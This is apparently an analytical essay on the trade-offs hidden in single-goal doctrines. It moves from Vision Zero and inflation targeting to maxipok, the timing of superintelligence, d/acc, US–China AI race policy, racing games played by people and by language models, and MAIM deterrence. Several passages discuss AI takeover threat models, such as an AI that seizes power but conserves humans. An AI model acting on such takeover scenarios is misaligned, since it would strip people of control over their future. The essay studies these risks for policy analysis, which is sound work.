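Other critics call the goal irrational because nobody will ever reach it, so the people responsible will lose heart. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson answered them in a 2007 article, *Vision Zero: Is it irrational?* They argue that a goal is rational if having it helps people get closer to it. That depends on whether the goal is precise, whether people can check their progress, whether they can move nearer to it, and whether it motivates them. A goal of zero deaths can meet all four conditions even if no country ever reaches it. This is a good reply to the charge of irrationality,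 but a goal can meet these conditions and still take money from something better.

The usual alternative is cost-benefit analysis, in which a government pays for safety until saving another life would cost more than the official value of a life. But Elvik (2018) describes an analysis for Norway in which the best speed limits were higher than most of the existing ones. This would mean that Norway has too few road deaths, which, as he says, most people would find hard to accept. *How to trade safety against cost, time and other impacts* (2019) argues that researchers have never produced a credible money value for life and limb, so the method can't identify the right balance. If so, refusing to set a value may be no worse than using one that isn't credible.

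Sweden still trades road safety against other goals, even when nobody says so. Parliament could end nearly all road deaths by banning cars, but it doesn't. Sweden now makes the trade-off in yearly decisions about how fast to rebuild roads and lower speed limits. Trafikverket's *How dreams can become reality*, a book for the doctrine's twentieth anniversary, lists road safety with clean air and accessibility as goals "that are not pitted against each other". Sometimes they don't conflict, but cutting a limit from 90 to 80 km/h adds more than three minutes to a 40-kilometre drive, which matters to people who live far from a hospital or a job.

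### How much credit Vision Zero deserves

According to Econlife (2018), Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1996 to 270 in 2017. The government had originally aimed to reach 270 by 2007, but missed that target by about 200 deaths.

Halving road deaths is an achievement, but it is hard to credit most of it to the doctrine. Swedish road deaths had already been falling by roughly 3% a year, from about 1,300 a year in the late 1960s, and they fell at roughly the same rate from 1996 to 2017. Great Britain had no national goal of zero and put a money value on each death a road scheme would prevent, yet its road deaths also halved over the same period, from about 3,600 to about 1,800. Cars and emergency medicine improved in both countries.

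Vision Zero may still have helped. Sweden already had some of the safest roads in the world when it adopted the policy, and the easiest improvements tend to come first, so keeping up the old rate of improvement may have taken more effort each year. The evidence is better for single measures than for the national total. After Sweden put cable barriers down the middle of many country roads, deaths on those roads fell by roughly three-quarters. Engineers could have built the barriers without Vision Zero, but a doctrine that made head-on crashes at 90 km/h unacceptable probably got them built sooner, though how much sooner is a guess. Trafikverket concedes that nobody knows exactly how many lives Vision Zero has saved.

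### When one target costs nothing

New Zealand adopted the first formal inflation target in 1990, and dozens of countries followed. The central bank announces a target, often 2% a year, and raises or lowers interest rates to meet it. People also care about jobs and output. Tinbergen's rule implies that interest rates alone shouldn't be able to manage these and inflation together, but for years they seemed to.

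Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí explained why in a 2007 article, *Real Wage Rigidities and the New Keynesian Model*. In the standard model they started from, inflation follows

π = β × π_e + κ × (y − y_n)

Here π is inflation, measured as its distance from the target, and π_e is what people expect it to be next period. β is a number just below 1. y is output, and y_n is "natural" output, which the economy would produce if every price could adjust at once. κ measures how strongly a boom or slump moves prices.

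If people expect the bank to meet its target, expected inflation (π_e) is zero. The bank can then hold inflation (π) at zero only by keeping output (y) at its natural level (y_n). That level is below the best the economy could reach, because firms have some power to overcharge, but in this simple model the gap is constant. Holding inflation steady therefore also keeps output a constant distance below its best level, which is as much as interest rates can do. Blanchard and Galí called this the "divine coincidence".

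It disappears when something raises costs directly. Add a term u for such a shock:

π = β × π_e + κ × (y − y_n) + u

Suppose κ is 0.5 and the shock adds 2 percentage points to inflation, while people still expect inflation to return to target. To keep inflation at zero, the bank has to push output 4% below its natural level. If it minds lost output as well, it can minimise π² + λ(y − y_n)², where λ is the weight it puts on output:

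| Weight on output (λ) | Inflation above target | Output below natural level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 4% |
| 0.25 | 1 point | 2% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 points | 1% |

All three banks could announce the same 2% target, and they would behave identically before the shock, so nobody could have learned λ by watching them.

Other economists had often added u to the equation without explaining it. Blanchard and Galí explained it by real wages that adjust slowly. When oil prices rise, an importing country becomes poorer and its best attainable output falls somewhat. If real wages fell at once, firms would keep most of their workers. If real wages fall slowly, firms cut more jobs, and natural output drops further than the best attainable level. A central bank that holds inflation steady then keeps output at its natural level, which makes the slump deeper than the oil shock required.

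In July 2008, after oil and food prices had pushed euro-area inflation to about 4%, the European Central Bank raised its main interest rate to 4.25%, although output had already begun to shrink. It cut the rate in October, after the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The increase had some justification, because officials feared that wages would rise in response to prices, and the European treaties make price stability the bank's primary objective. But the inflation figure pointed towards higher rates when the economy needed lower ones, and few people would have expected that conflict a year earlier.

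A single aim does little harm while the goals behind it are compatible, but it misleads people once those goals conflict. People can't learn how to choose between them from successes that came before the conflict. By Spear's account, NASA's first small missions fitted fairly well within their budgets, so Goldin could learn very little from nine successes in ten about what would happen when he tightened budgets further. Likewise, an AI developer whose safer models have also sold better can learn very little from that record about what will happen if safety and sales conflict.

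Britain planned for conflicts between its inflation target and employment. If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why, what the Bank will do about it and how long that should take. The governor can use the letter to argue for a slow return to target because a fast one would put too many people out of work. The rule doesn't fix λ, but it forces the Bank to discuss the conflict in public while there is still time to object.

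## Survival first: ranking existential risk above other goals

Under the 2013 wording of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good (the good of everybody, present or future, without favourites) should "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'". An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule makes its trade-off with other goals explicit. If people apply it literally, every other goal gives way to even the smallest gain in the chance of an OK outcome.

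Survival alone doesn't make an outcome OK. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine an AI that takes power but conserves humans, as humans have conserved giant pandas. Humanity survives but has lost its future, so this counts as an existential catastrophe. A global tyranny that nobody can ever escape also counts as one.

### The argument from a long future

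The case for maxipok starts from the number of people who may yet live. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, another 130 trillion people would be born. An existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of those births. Cutting its probability by one in a million would therefore be worth about 130 million lives in expectation, more than almost any other project could save.

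The size of the future depends on later dangers as well as present ones. If every century carried a 1% chance of extinction, humanity would last about 10,000 years on average, and the same cut in risk would be worth about 1.3 million lives. The argument therefore weakens the more dangerous someone expects the world to remain. Many people who put survival first expect the danger to pass, perhaps because advanced AI or settlements in space will make humanity much harder to destroy. They may be right, but the largest numbers in the argument depend on that forecast.

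Multiplying huge values by tiny probabilities also has uncomfortable results. With 130 trillion lives at stake, a one-in-a-trillion cut in the risk is worth 130 lives, so this reasoning would justify letting 100 people die for a benefit nobody could detect. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The problem matters less when the risk is large and a policy clearly reduces it.

More often, people don't know which policy reduces the risk. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* points out that someone worried about AI could try to slow its development, or continue it in the hope of solving alignment before less careful developers build a dangerous system. The choice depends on a forecast about AI, which Maxipok doesn't provide.

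### Futures that survive but fall short

MacAskill and Assadi accept that the long-term future matters enormously but reject maxipok. In their main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce the value of all future civilisation by 5%.

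They split the effect of any action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

Suppose a world government would raise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from 99% to 100%, but lower the average value of a future without catastrophe from 100 to 95. Expected value would rise by 1 because survival is more likely (0.01 × 100) and fall by 5 because the future is worse (1 × 5). Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would favour the government anyway because it includes only the gain. With the same loss of value, the government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5%.

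Maxipok would still be a good guide if the second part were always small, as it would be if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any decent civilisation will keep improving until it is close to ideal. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

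Another argument for putting survival first is that value has a ceiling, and a happy civilisation of a hundred billion people would be close to it. This works only if the ceiling is well above the value of the present world but below what most futures in which humanity survives would otherwise reach, which is a narrow range. Suffering also doesn't seem to have a matching floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad.

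One use of resources might instead be a thousand times better than any likely alternative, so that a future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that different groups might divide up the resources of space. If groups controlling 30% of those resources found the best use and the others didn't, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum, which is well short of the best outcome but far from worthless. This is their strongest point, because it doesn't depend on what the best use turns out to be.

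The objection also depends on changes short of catastrophe lasting. MacAskill and Assadi think some values or institutions are at least as likely to become effectively permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. An AI enforcing a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check each copy against the original. No institution has lasted anything like a million years, so history gives little evidence either way. If such changes fade, preventing extinction takes priority again. Oddly, though, preventing AI takeover would no longer be part of the goal, because an AI that killed everyone might still carry on a civilisation that humans had started.

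Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does. As an invented example, suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average surviving future achieves 20% of what is possible. The expected value is then 16% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 20%, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80%. The value of surviving futures has much more room to improve, but it may also be much harder to improve.

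Several defenders of maxipok made a good reply in the discussion of *Against Maxipok*. Bostrom called maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", so a counterexample doesn't refute it. It should be judged by whether it gives better advice than other simple rules. MacAskill and Assadi want people to work on "grand challenges", in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Nobody can measure a thousandth of the future's value, so advocates of almost any cause could claim that it qualifies.

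One defender also offers a weaker form of Dichotomy, which holds that most permanent mistakes would destroy more than 90% of the future's value and so would already count as existential catastrophes. Another thinks maxipok is easier to coordinate around, because America, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values should shape it.

These replies are convincing for temporary measures, such as security at a virus laboratory, but less so for a permanent world government, where the main objection is the harm to future generations. The word "OK" also conceals a choice about how large a loss is "drastic". If the threshold is half of humanity's potential, a planner applying maxipok would ignore a permanent loss of 49% and do almost anything to avoid one of 51%.

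### Surveillance and liberty

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments would have to confiscate glass, raid homes and watch everybody, and even then people would destroy many cities.

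Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop small groups, states can't reliably solve global problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction, so someone who rejects maxipok can still take the hypothesis seriously.

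According to Bostrom, a general defence against black balls would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, in some cases before anyone invents the technology. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" monitored by "freedom officers". He presents it as an extreme illustration and discusses its dangers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on grounds of liberty, at first treated the panopticon as his proposed solution, but its writer conceded to a reader that Bostrom was giving one reason for surveillance, which other reasons could outweigh. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

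Maxipok captures only part of what is wrong with the panopticon. Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of a technological catastrophe from 3% to 1% but create a 1.5% chance of permanent tyranny. The total risk would fall to about 2.5%, so a planner applying maxipok would choose surveillance. If the chance of tyranny were 2.5%, the planner would reject surveillance. In both cases, the planner would ignore the loss of privacy that everyone would certainly suffer for decades, because humanity's potential would survive it.

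Bostrom also lists narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own synthesis machines. This protects against fewer threats than the panopticon but restricts far fewer people, so someone who values both liberty and survival has a reason to try it first. Someone who values only survival would prefer the panopticon if it were even slightly safer.

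### What a year of delay costs

Caution can also deprive people of a technology's benefits. Suppose a developer could launch a powerful AI system today with a 10% chance of catastrophe. A year of safety work would cut the risk to 8%, and a second year to 7.5%, but each year of delay would lose 1% of the value at stake.

| Delay | Chance of catastrophe | Value if the launch succeeds | Expected value |
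|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100 | 90.00 |
| One year | 8% | 99 | 91.08 |
| Two years | 7.5% | 98 | 90.65 |

Only the first year is worth taking, but somebody applying maxipok would also take the second, and a third if it reduced the total risk at all.

This result depends on the 1% figure. If the value at stake is a million years of civilisation, a year's delay loses about a millionth of it, and the second year is clearly worthwhile. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that on such a view even very long delays could be justified if they made catastrophe less likely. People alive today would lose much more from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year, and advanced medicine might save many of them.

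Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what would be best for existing people alone. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, but a successful launch would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching at once, with a chance x of killing everybody, raises life expectancy if

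(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1400), and r is how fast safety work reduces the risk. Some of the results are:

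| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is slow, the model recommends launching at a frightening level of risk, because waiting achieves so little.

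The model exaggerates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the real rate, because it gives everyone the same chance of dying at any age. With the real rate of 0.75%, the threshold in the second row falls from 19% to about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 20% grows from 8 months to about 11 years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die faster as they age, but the wait should probably be years rather than months. The 8-month wait also grows, to 2.6 years, under one of Bostrom's own refinements, in which people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait.

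In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Proposals to pace AI development raise the same question of when extra time is most useful.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Chips could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, which would rule out most of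 the waits in the table.

The average also hides a conflict between people's interests. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a five-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old very probably will and would benefit from the extra safety.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance. If only the welfare of existing people counts, and only AI can greatly extend their lives, then accepting a large gamble on AI follows almost automatically. The reader also argued that existing people do care about humanity's future, since almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive went on to live a happy life.

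Replying to a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. The survey partly supports Bostrom, but caring less about the future is very different from not caring at all. In another reply, Bostrom said he would not argue that this moral view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered.

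The critics are right that the result depends on the moral view, and the surgery comparison makes this easy to forget. But the paper quantifies a loss that maxipok leaves out. A person who cares about both existing people and future generations has to decide how much weight to give each, and that decision could change the best length of a pause from months to decades.

### Speeding up defence

The delay models treat the pace of technology as a single variable. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people, especially against existential risks. On this view, the order of invention matters more than the overall speed. The world is much safer if one-week vaccine production arrives before the ability to design a deadly virus than if it arrives after. In Tinbergen's terms, this adds a second instrument,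 so people may be able to reduce risk while giving up fewer benefits.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related doctrine, d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for defence, but also decentralisation and democracy. He wants people to build protection that doesn't depend on a powerful central authority, such as better air filtration, secure software, and tools that help people judge claims online. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would slow an epidemic without requiring anyone to wear a surveillance device.

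AI suits this approach better than nuclear weapons would have. Convergence Analysis points out that a nuclear weapon can't defend against one already launched, while advanced AI can strengthen defence as well as attack. But the same AI tool can often be used for both purposes.

Whether a program that finds software flaws is defensive depends on who gets it first and how quickly each side can use it. Suppose it finds 100 flaws in a hospital's computers, and attackers need a month to exploit them. The program makes patients safer if the hospital fixes the flaws within a week, but it puts them in danger if attackers have the same program and the hospital updates its software once a year.

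Neither doctrine specifies who should make that judgement. The company selling the tool, an investor, or a government agency may end up making it, and each may have reasons to call its own project defensive. An AI company could describe its most powerful model as defensive because it finds software flaws, and then use d/acc to justify building it faster.

A useful test is whether a technology would still make people safer if attackers had it too. Air filters and most vaccines pass. The flaw-finding program may pass only if defenders get it first, so somebody has to control access. That creates a conflict within d/acc between defence and decentralisation. Bostrom's plan for DNA synthesis has the same difficulty. The plan would make it harder for a terrorist to build a virus, but a scientist in a country without an approved provider might need a foreign company's permission to develop a vaccine.

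## Doctrines for states: winning the race and deterring rivals

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out the American government's doctrine that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, similar to the space race, and has to win it. The main alternative is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any AI project that might let one state dominate the others. A government can't easily follow both, because under deterrence an open bid for dominance gives rivals a reason to attack.

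### What counts as winning

According to the plan, whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The White House also wants America to have the most powerful AI systems, apply AI more inventively than anyone else, and sell it to the rest of the world. Later statements have not made the goal more specific. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI wins" and his assurance that America leads "China, and all others" and will keep doing so. A commission that advises Congress on China was more specific in 2024, when it recommended trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

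These prizes call for different policies:

| What counts as winning | Sell advanced chips to China? | Let anyone download strong models? |
|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence first | No, rivals would train AI on them | No, rivals would build on them |
| Selling the most AI worldwide | Yes, China is a huge market | Often, if it makes American models the standard |
| Military advantage | No | Probably not |
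| Using AI most widely at home | Makes little difference | Yes, small firms and universities can adapt them |

The White House wants American open-weight models to become a global standard. It also wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation, although anyone, including adversaries, can download and modify open-weight models.

The plan has a similar problem with regulation. It mostly treats rules as red tape that slows American companies down, but it also explains that hospitals and other large organisations have been slow to adopt AI partly because they distrust it and lack clear standards for managing its risks. If winning the race means achieving wide adoption, some safety rules would help America win.

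The space race had a finish line, the first Moon landing, and America's win was permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI has a comparable finish line only if it gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. Competition for market share has no finish line, since a country can lead one year and trail the next, so officials who plan to be careful once America has won would not know when to start.

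The plan does little to resolve direct conflicts between speed and safety. It has government scientists work with developers to test frontier models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but it specifies no consequences if they find such dangers.

### Selling chips and withholding them

The plan's chip policy divides the world into allies and adversaries. It calls for the government to sell allies the whole American package of chips, models and software, so that they don't buy from rivals. It would deny adversaries advanced chips through location checks built into the hardware, new controls on parts for chipmaking machines, and tariffs on countries that won't cooperate.

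This division doesn't work for a country that is both an adversary and a valuable customer, as China is. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export controls. It reversed that decision in July, the same month as the plan. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, explained that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, but keep the best ones back. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue.

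Suppose, with invented numbers, that American developers have 10 million advanced chips and Chinese developers have 2 million, all made in China. Selling China 2 million American chips would cut the American lead in computing power from 5:1 to 2.5:1, but raise the American share of chips in China from zero to half. Officials would disagree about whether this was progress in the race, depending on whether they wanted to gain market share or protect the lead.

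Supporters of sales reply that Chinese companies would make fewer of their own chips if they could buy Nvidia's. But the lead would stay at 5 to 1 only if every chip sold replaced a Chinese one. That seems unlikely because the Chinese government wants self-sufficiency whatever Nvidia offers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that President Xi Jinping told senior officials in April 2025 to master high-end chips. Sales may still be worthwhile for the revenue, but "win the race" gives an official no way to weigh revenue against the lead.

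### The case for racing and the case against it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to AGI but set out the case for it in some detail. AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so getting it sooner is better. Safety researchers may need advanced systems to study and to help with their work. And if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one. On this view, the payoffs to one country look like this:

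| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute two of the numbers. They cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both states race, because a race makes several catastrophes more likely. AI might take over, but obedient AI could also help a small group seize power, and a country that feared losing might start a war. Solving the alignment problem would prevent only the takeover. They also worry that if AI could find a rival's submarines, the rival might launch its nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them.

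The payoff assigned to racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage probably requires a large lead. A trailing country can steal the leader's models, train its own on their answers, or attack the leader's data centres. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-equipped state attackers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still never worse than holding back. With the new payoffs, both choices yield 3 if the rival holds back. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0.

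Their case also depends on their claim that racing provokes the rival to race. Suppose China would certainly race if America did. Racing would then be worth 1 to America. Holding back would be worth 3 if China also held back and 0 if it didn't, so it would be the better choice if China were more than one-third likely to hold back too. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so one-third isn't an estimate, but the calculation shows how much America's better choice depends on China's intentions.

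In 2025 they found little evidence of a true race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Open-weight releases are weak evidence against a race, since a country that is behind may publish its models to undercut the leader. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

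### Giving up regulation for speed

Abiri, a legal scholar, identifies a "Regulation Sacrifice" in the race doctrine, the view that each month gained adds more to national security than any oversight could. This view has the merit of ranking its goals, with competition above caution. Abiri argues that it assumes that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the speed makes the country safer overall.

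Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Such gaps can shrink just because a test has become too easy to tell good models apart, and in late 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind. Abiri is probably right that leads are short, but even a short lead could matter if it grew as quickly as supporters of racing expect.

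On the second assumption, he argues that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and cites research showing that environmental regulation has had little effect on competitiveness. That research covers industries where firms compete over years, but a frontier AI developer with a three-month lead would lose a third of it to a one-month safety test.

Abiri's strongest argument, which concerns the third assumption, is that without oversight, models that help people make biological weapons would spread to the country's enemies as well. The White House seems to partly accept this. Its plan would require federally funded laboratories to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would enforce the rule instead of trusting suppliers' word. American policy is therefore less extreme than the view Abiri attacks, at least for biology.

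He also notes that OpenAI stands to gain from the doctrine. In 2025 it warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and in the same submission it complained about state AI laws. The warning may be correct, but OpenAI would benefit from weaker state laws either way.

### When racing is rational

In a two-player model, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a self-interested country should race to superintelligence and when it should pause. The answer depends on four quantities:

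- **The capability gap** is how far one country is ahead, which affects its chance of winning.
- **The winner's advantage, W,** runs from 0, if the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of catastrophe, C,** measures how bad losing control of AI would be, relative to the benefit of a safe win. If C is 5, a catastrophe is five times as bad as a win is good.
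- **Technological uncertainty, σ,** reflects how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, the country that is ahead is less sure of winning.

Racing makes a country faster but carries a risk r of catastrophe for everyone if that country wins. Roussel and colleagues set r at 15%, an assumption loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Let L be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the country should pause too when

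C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × L − 1

If the rival races, the country should still pause when

C ≥ ((1 − r) × W / r) × (e^(r/σ) − 1) × L − 1

The second threshold is higher when uncertainty is low, because a country that pauses alone will probably lose. Together, the thresholds for the two countries produce four "worlds". In Preemption both race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust each will pause only if it expects the other to. In Subversion the leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these ranges for C:

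| Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

So racing is the only rational choice for both countries if they think a catastrophe would be no more than one to three times as bad as winning would be good. A government that gave proper weight to the deaths of its own citizens would surely put this ratio, C, higher. Between evenly matched countries, however, mutual distrust could keep a race going until C reached 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to 2.2, while reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers it to 5.9. Convincing both governments that the winner won't take everything could therefore help end a race, even if neither became more worried about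 catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues present the result as support for a moratorium, but it is better evidence for caution, because pausing in their model is closer to very careful development. A country that pauses can still win the race, and it faces no risk of catastrophe from its own AI. Under a real moratorium, nobody would win, and the benefits of superintelligence would be delayed.

They also argue that governments increasingly fear catastrophe, citing President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety among other evidence. But Trump has since revoked that order, and the White House calls the previous administration's actions "dangerous". Public opinion supports them more. In a 2025 poll, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable.

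### Races between people and between language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a game in which about 340 people, playing in pairs, acted as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Safe earned 1 point if the opponent also chose Safe and 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. Unsafe earned 2.4 points against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

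The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players in this game can gain a lot from small departures from safety. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 points, even in the 90% group, because a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback. But if both players in that group always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7 points.

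The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. The clearest result was that players had roughly double the odds of choosing Unsafe in the round after their opponent chose it. The researchers hadn't planned to test for this, and the result shows only an association.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. The effect applied when both players had just chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis also included each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

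Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game. In the first five rounds, they chose Unsafe this often:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its choices were much less predictable from the opponent's last move. In larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the researchers described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

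It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the race only 22% of the time. A government that used a language model to simulate a rival might therefore learn more about the model and the prompt than about the rival.

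### China's "development and security"

Chinese leaders often describe their approach as coordinating "development and security". The country's 2023 rules for generative AI commit the state to giving the two equal emphasis, but this formula gives officials no way to choose between them when they conflict. It is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political stability as well as for accidents.

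The drafting of the 2023 rules gives some idea of how officials choose. Abiri reports that the final version was much less onerous for companies because it dropped a general licensing requirement and an unrealistic demand for accuracy. It kept the requirements for security assessments, algorithm registration and respect for "core socialist values". Officials put development first on licensing and political control first on content, but they could have cited the same formula to justify the opposite choices.

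The formula lets the leadership tighten or relax controls without announcing a change of doctrine. It also makes China's intentions hard to judge from abroad. At the April 2025 meeting, Xi called AI a strategic technology and also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", so Americans can quote him to argue either that China is racing or that negotiation is worth pursuing. Chinese leaders could reduce the pressure on America to race by stating which dangers would make them slow down.

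### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against racing for a monopoly on superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which works as follows:

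1. A state learns that a rival may soon build superintelligence. It fears that the rival will either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system.
2. It threatens to sabotage the project. It might use spies to corrupt the training of a model, then attack the computers or their power supply online, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort.
3. The rival expects sabotage and decides that a bid for dominance would fail or start a war.
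4. Since each state can do this to the other, both hold back and have a reason to negotiate.

The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the country's economy and armed forces, and making more chips at home so that it depends less on Taiwan.

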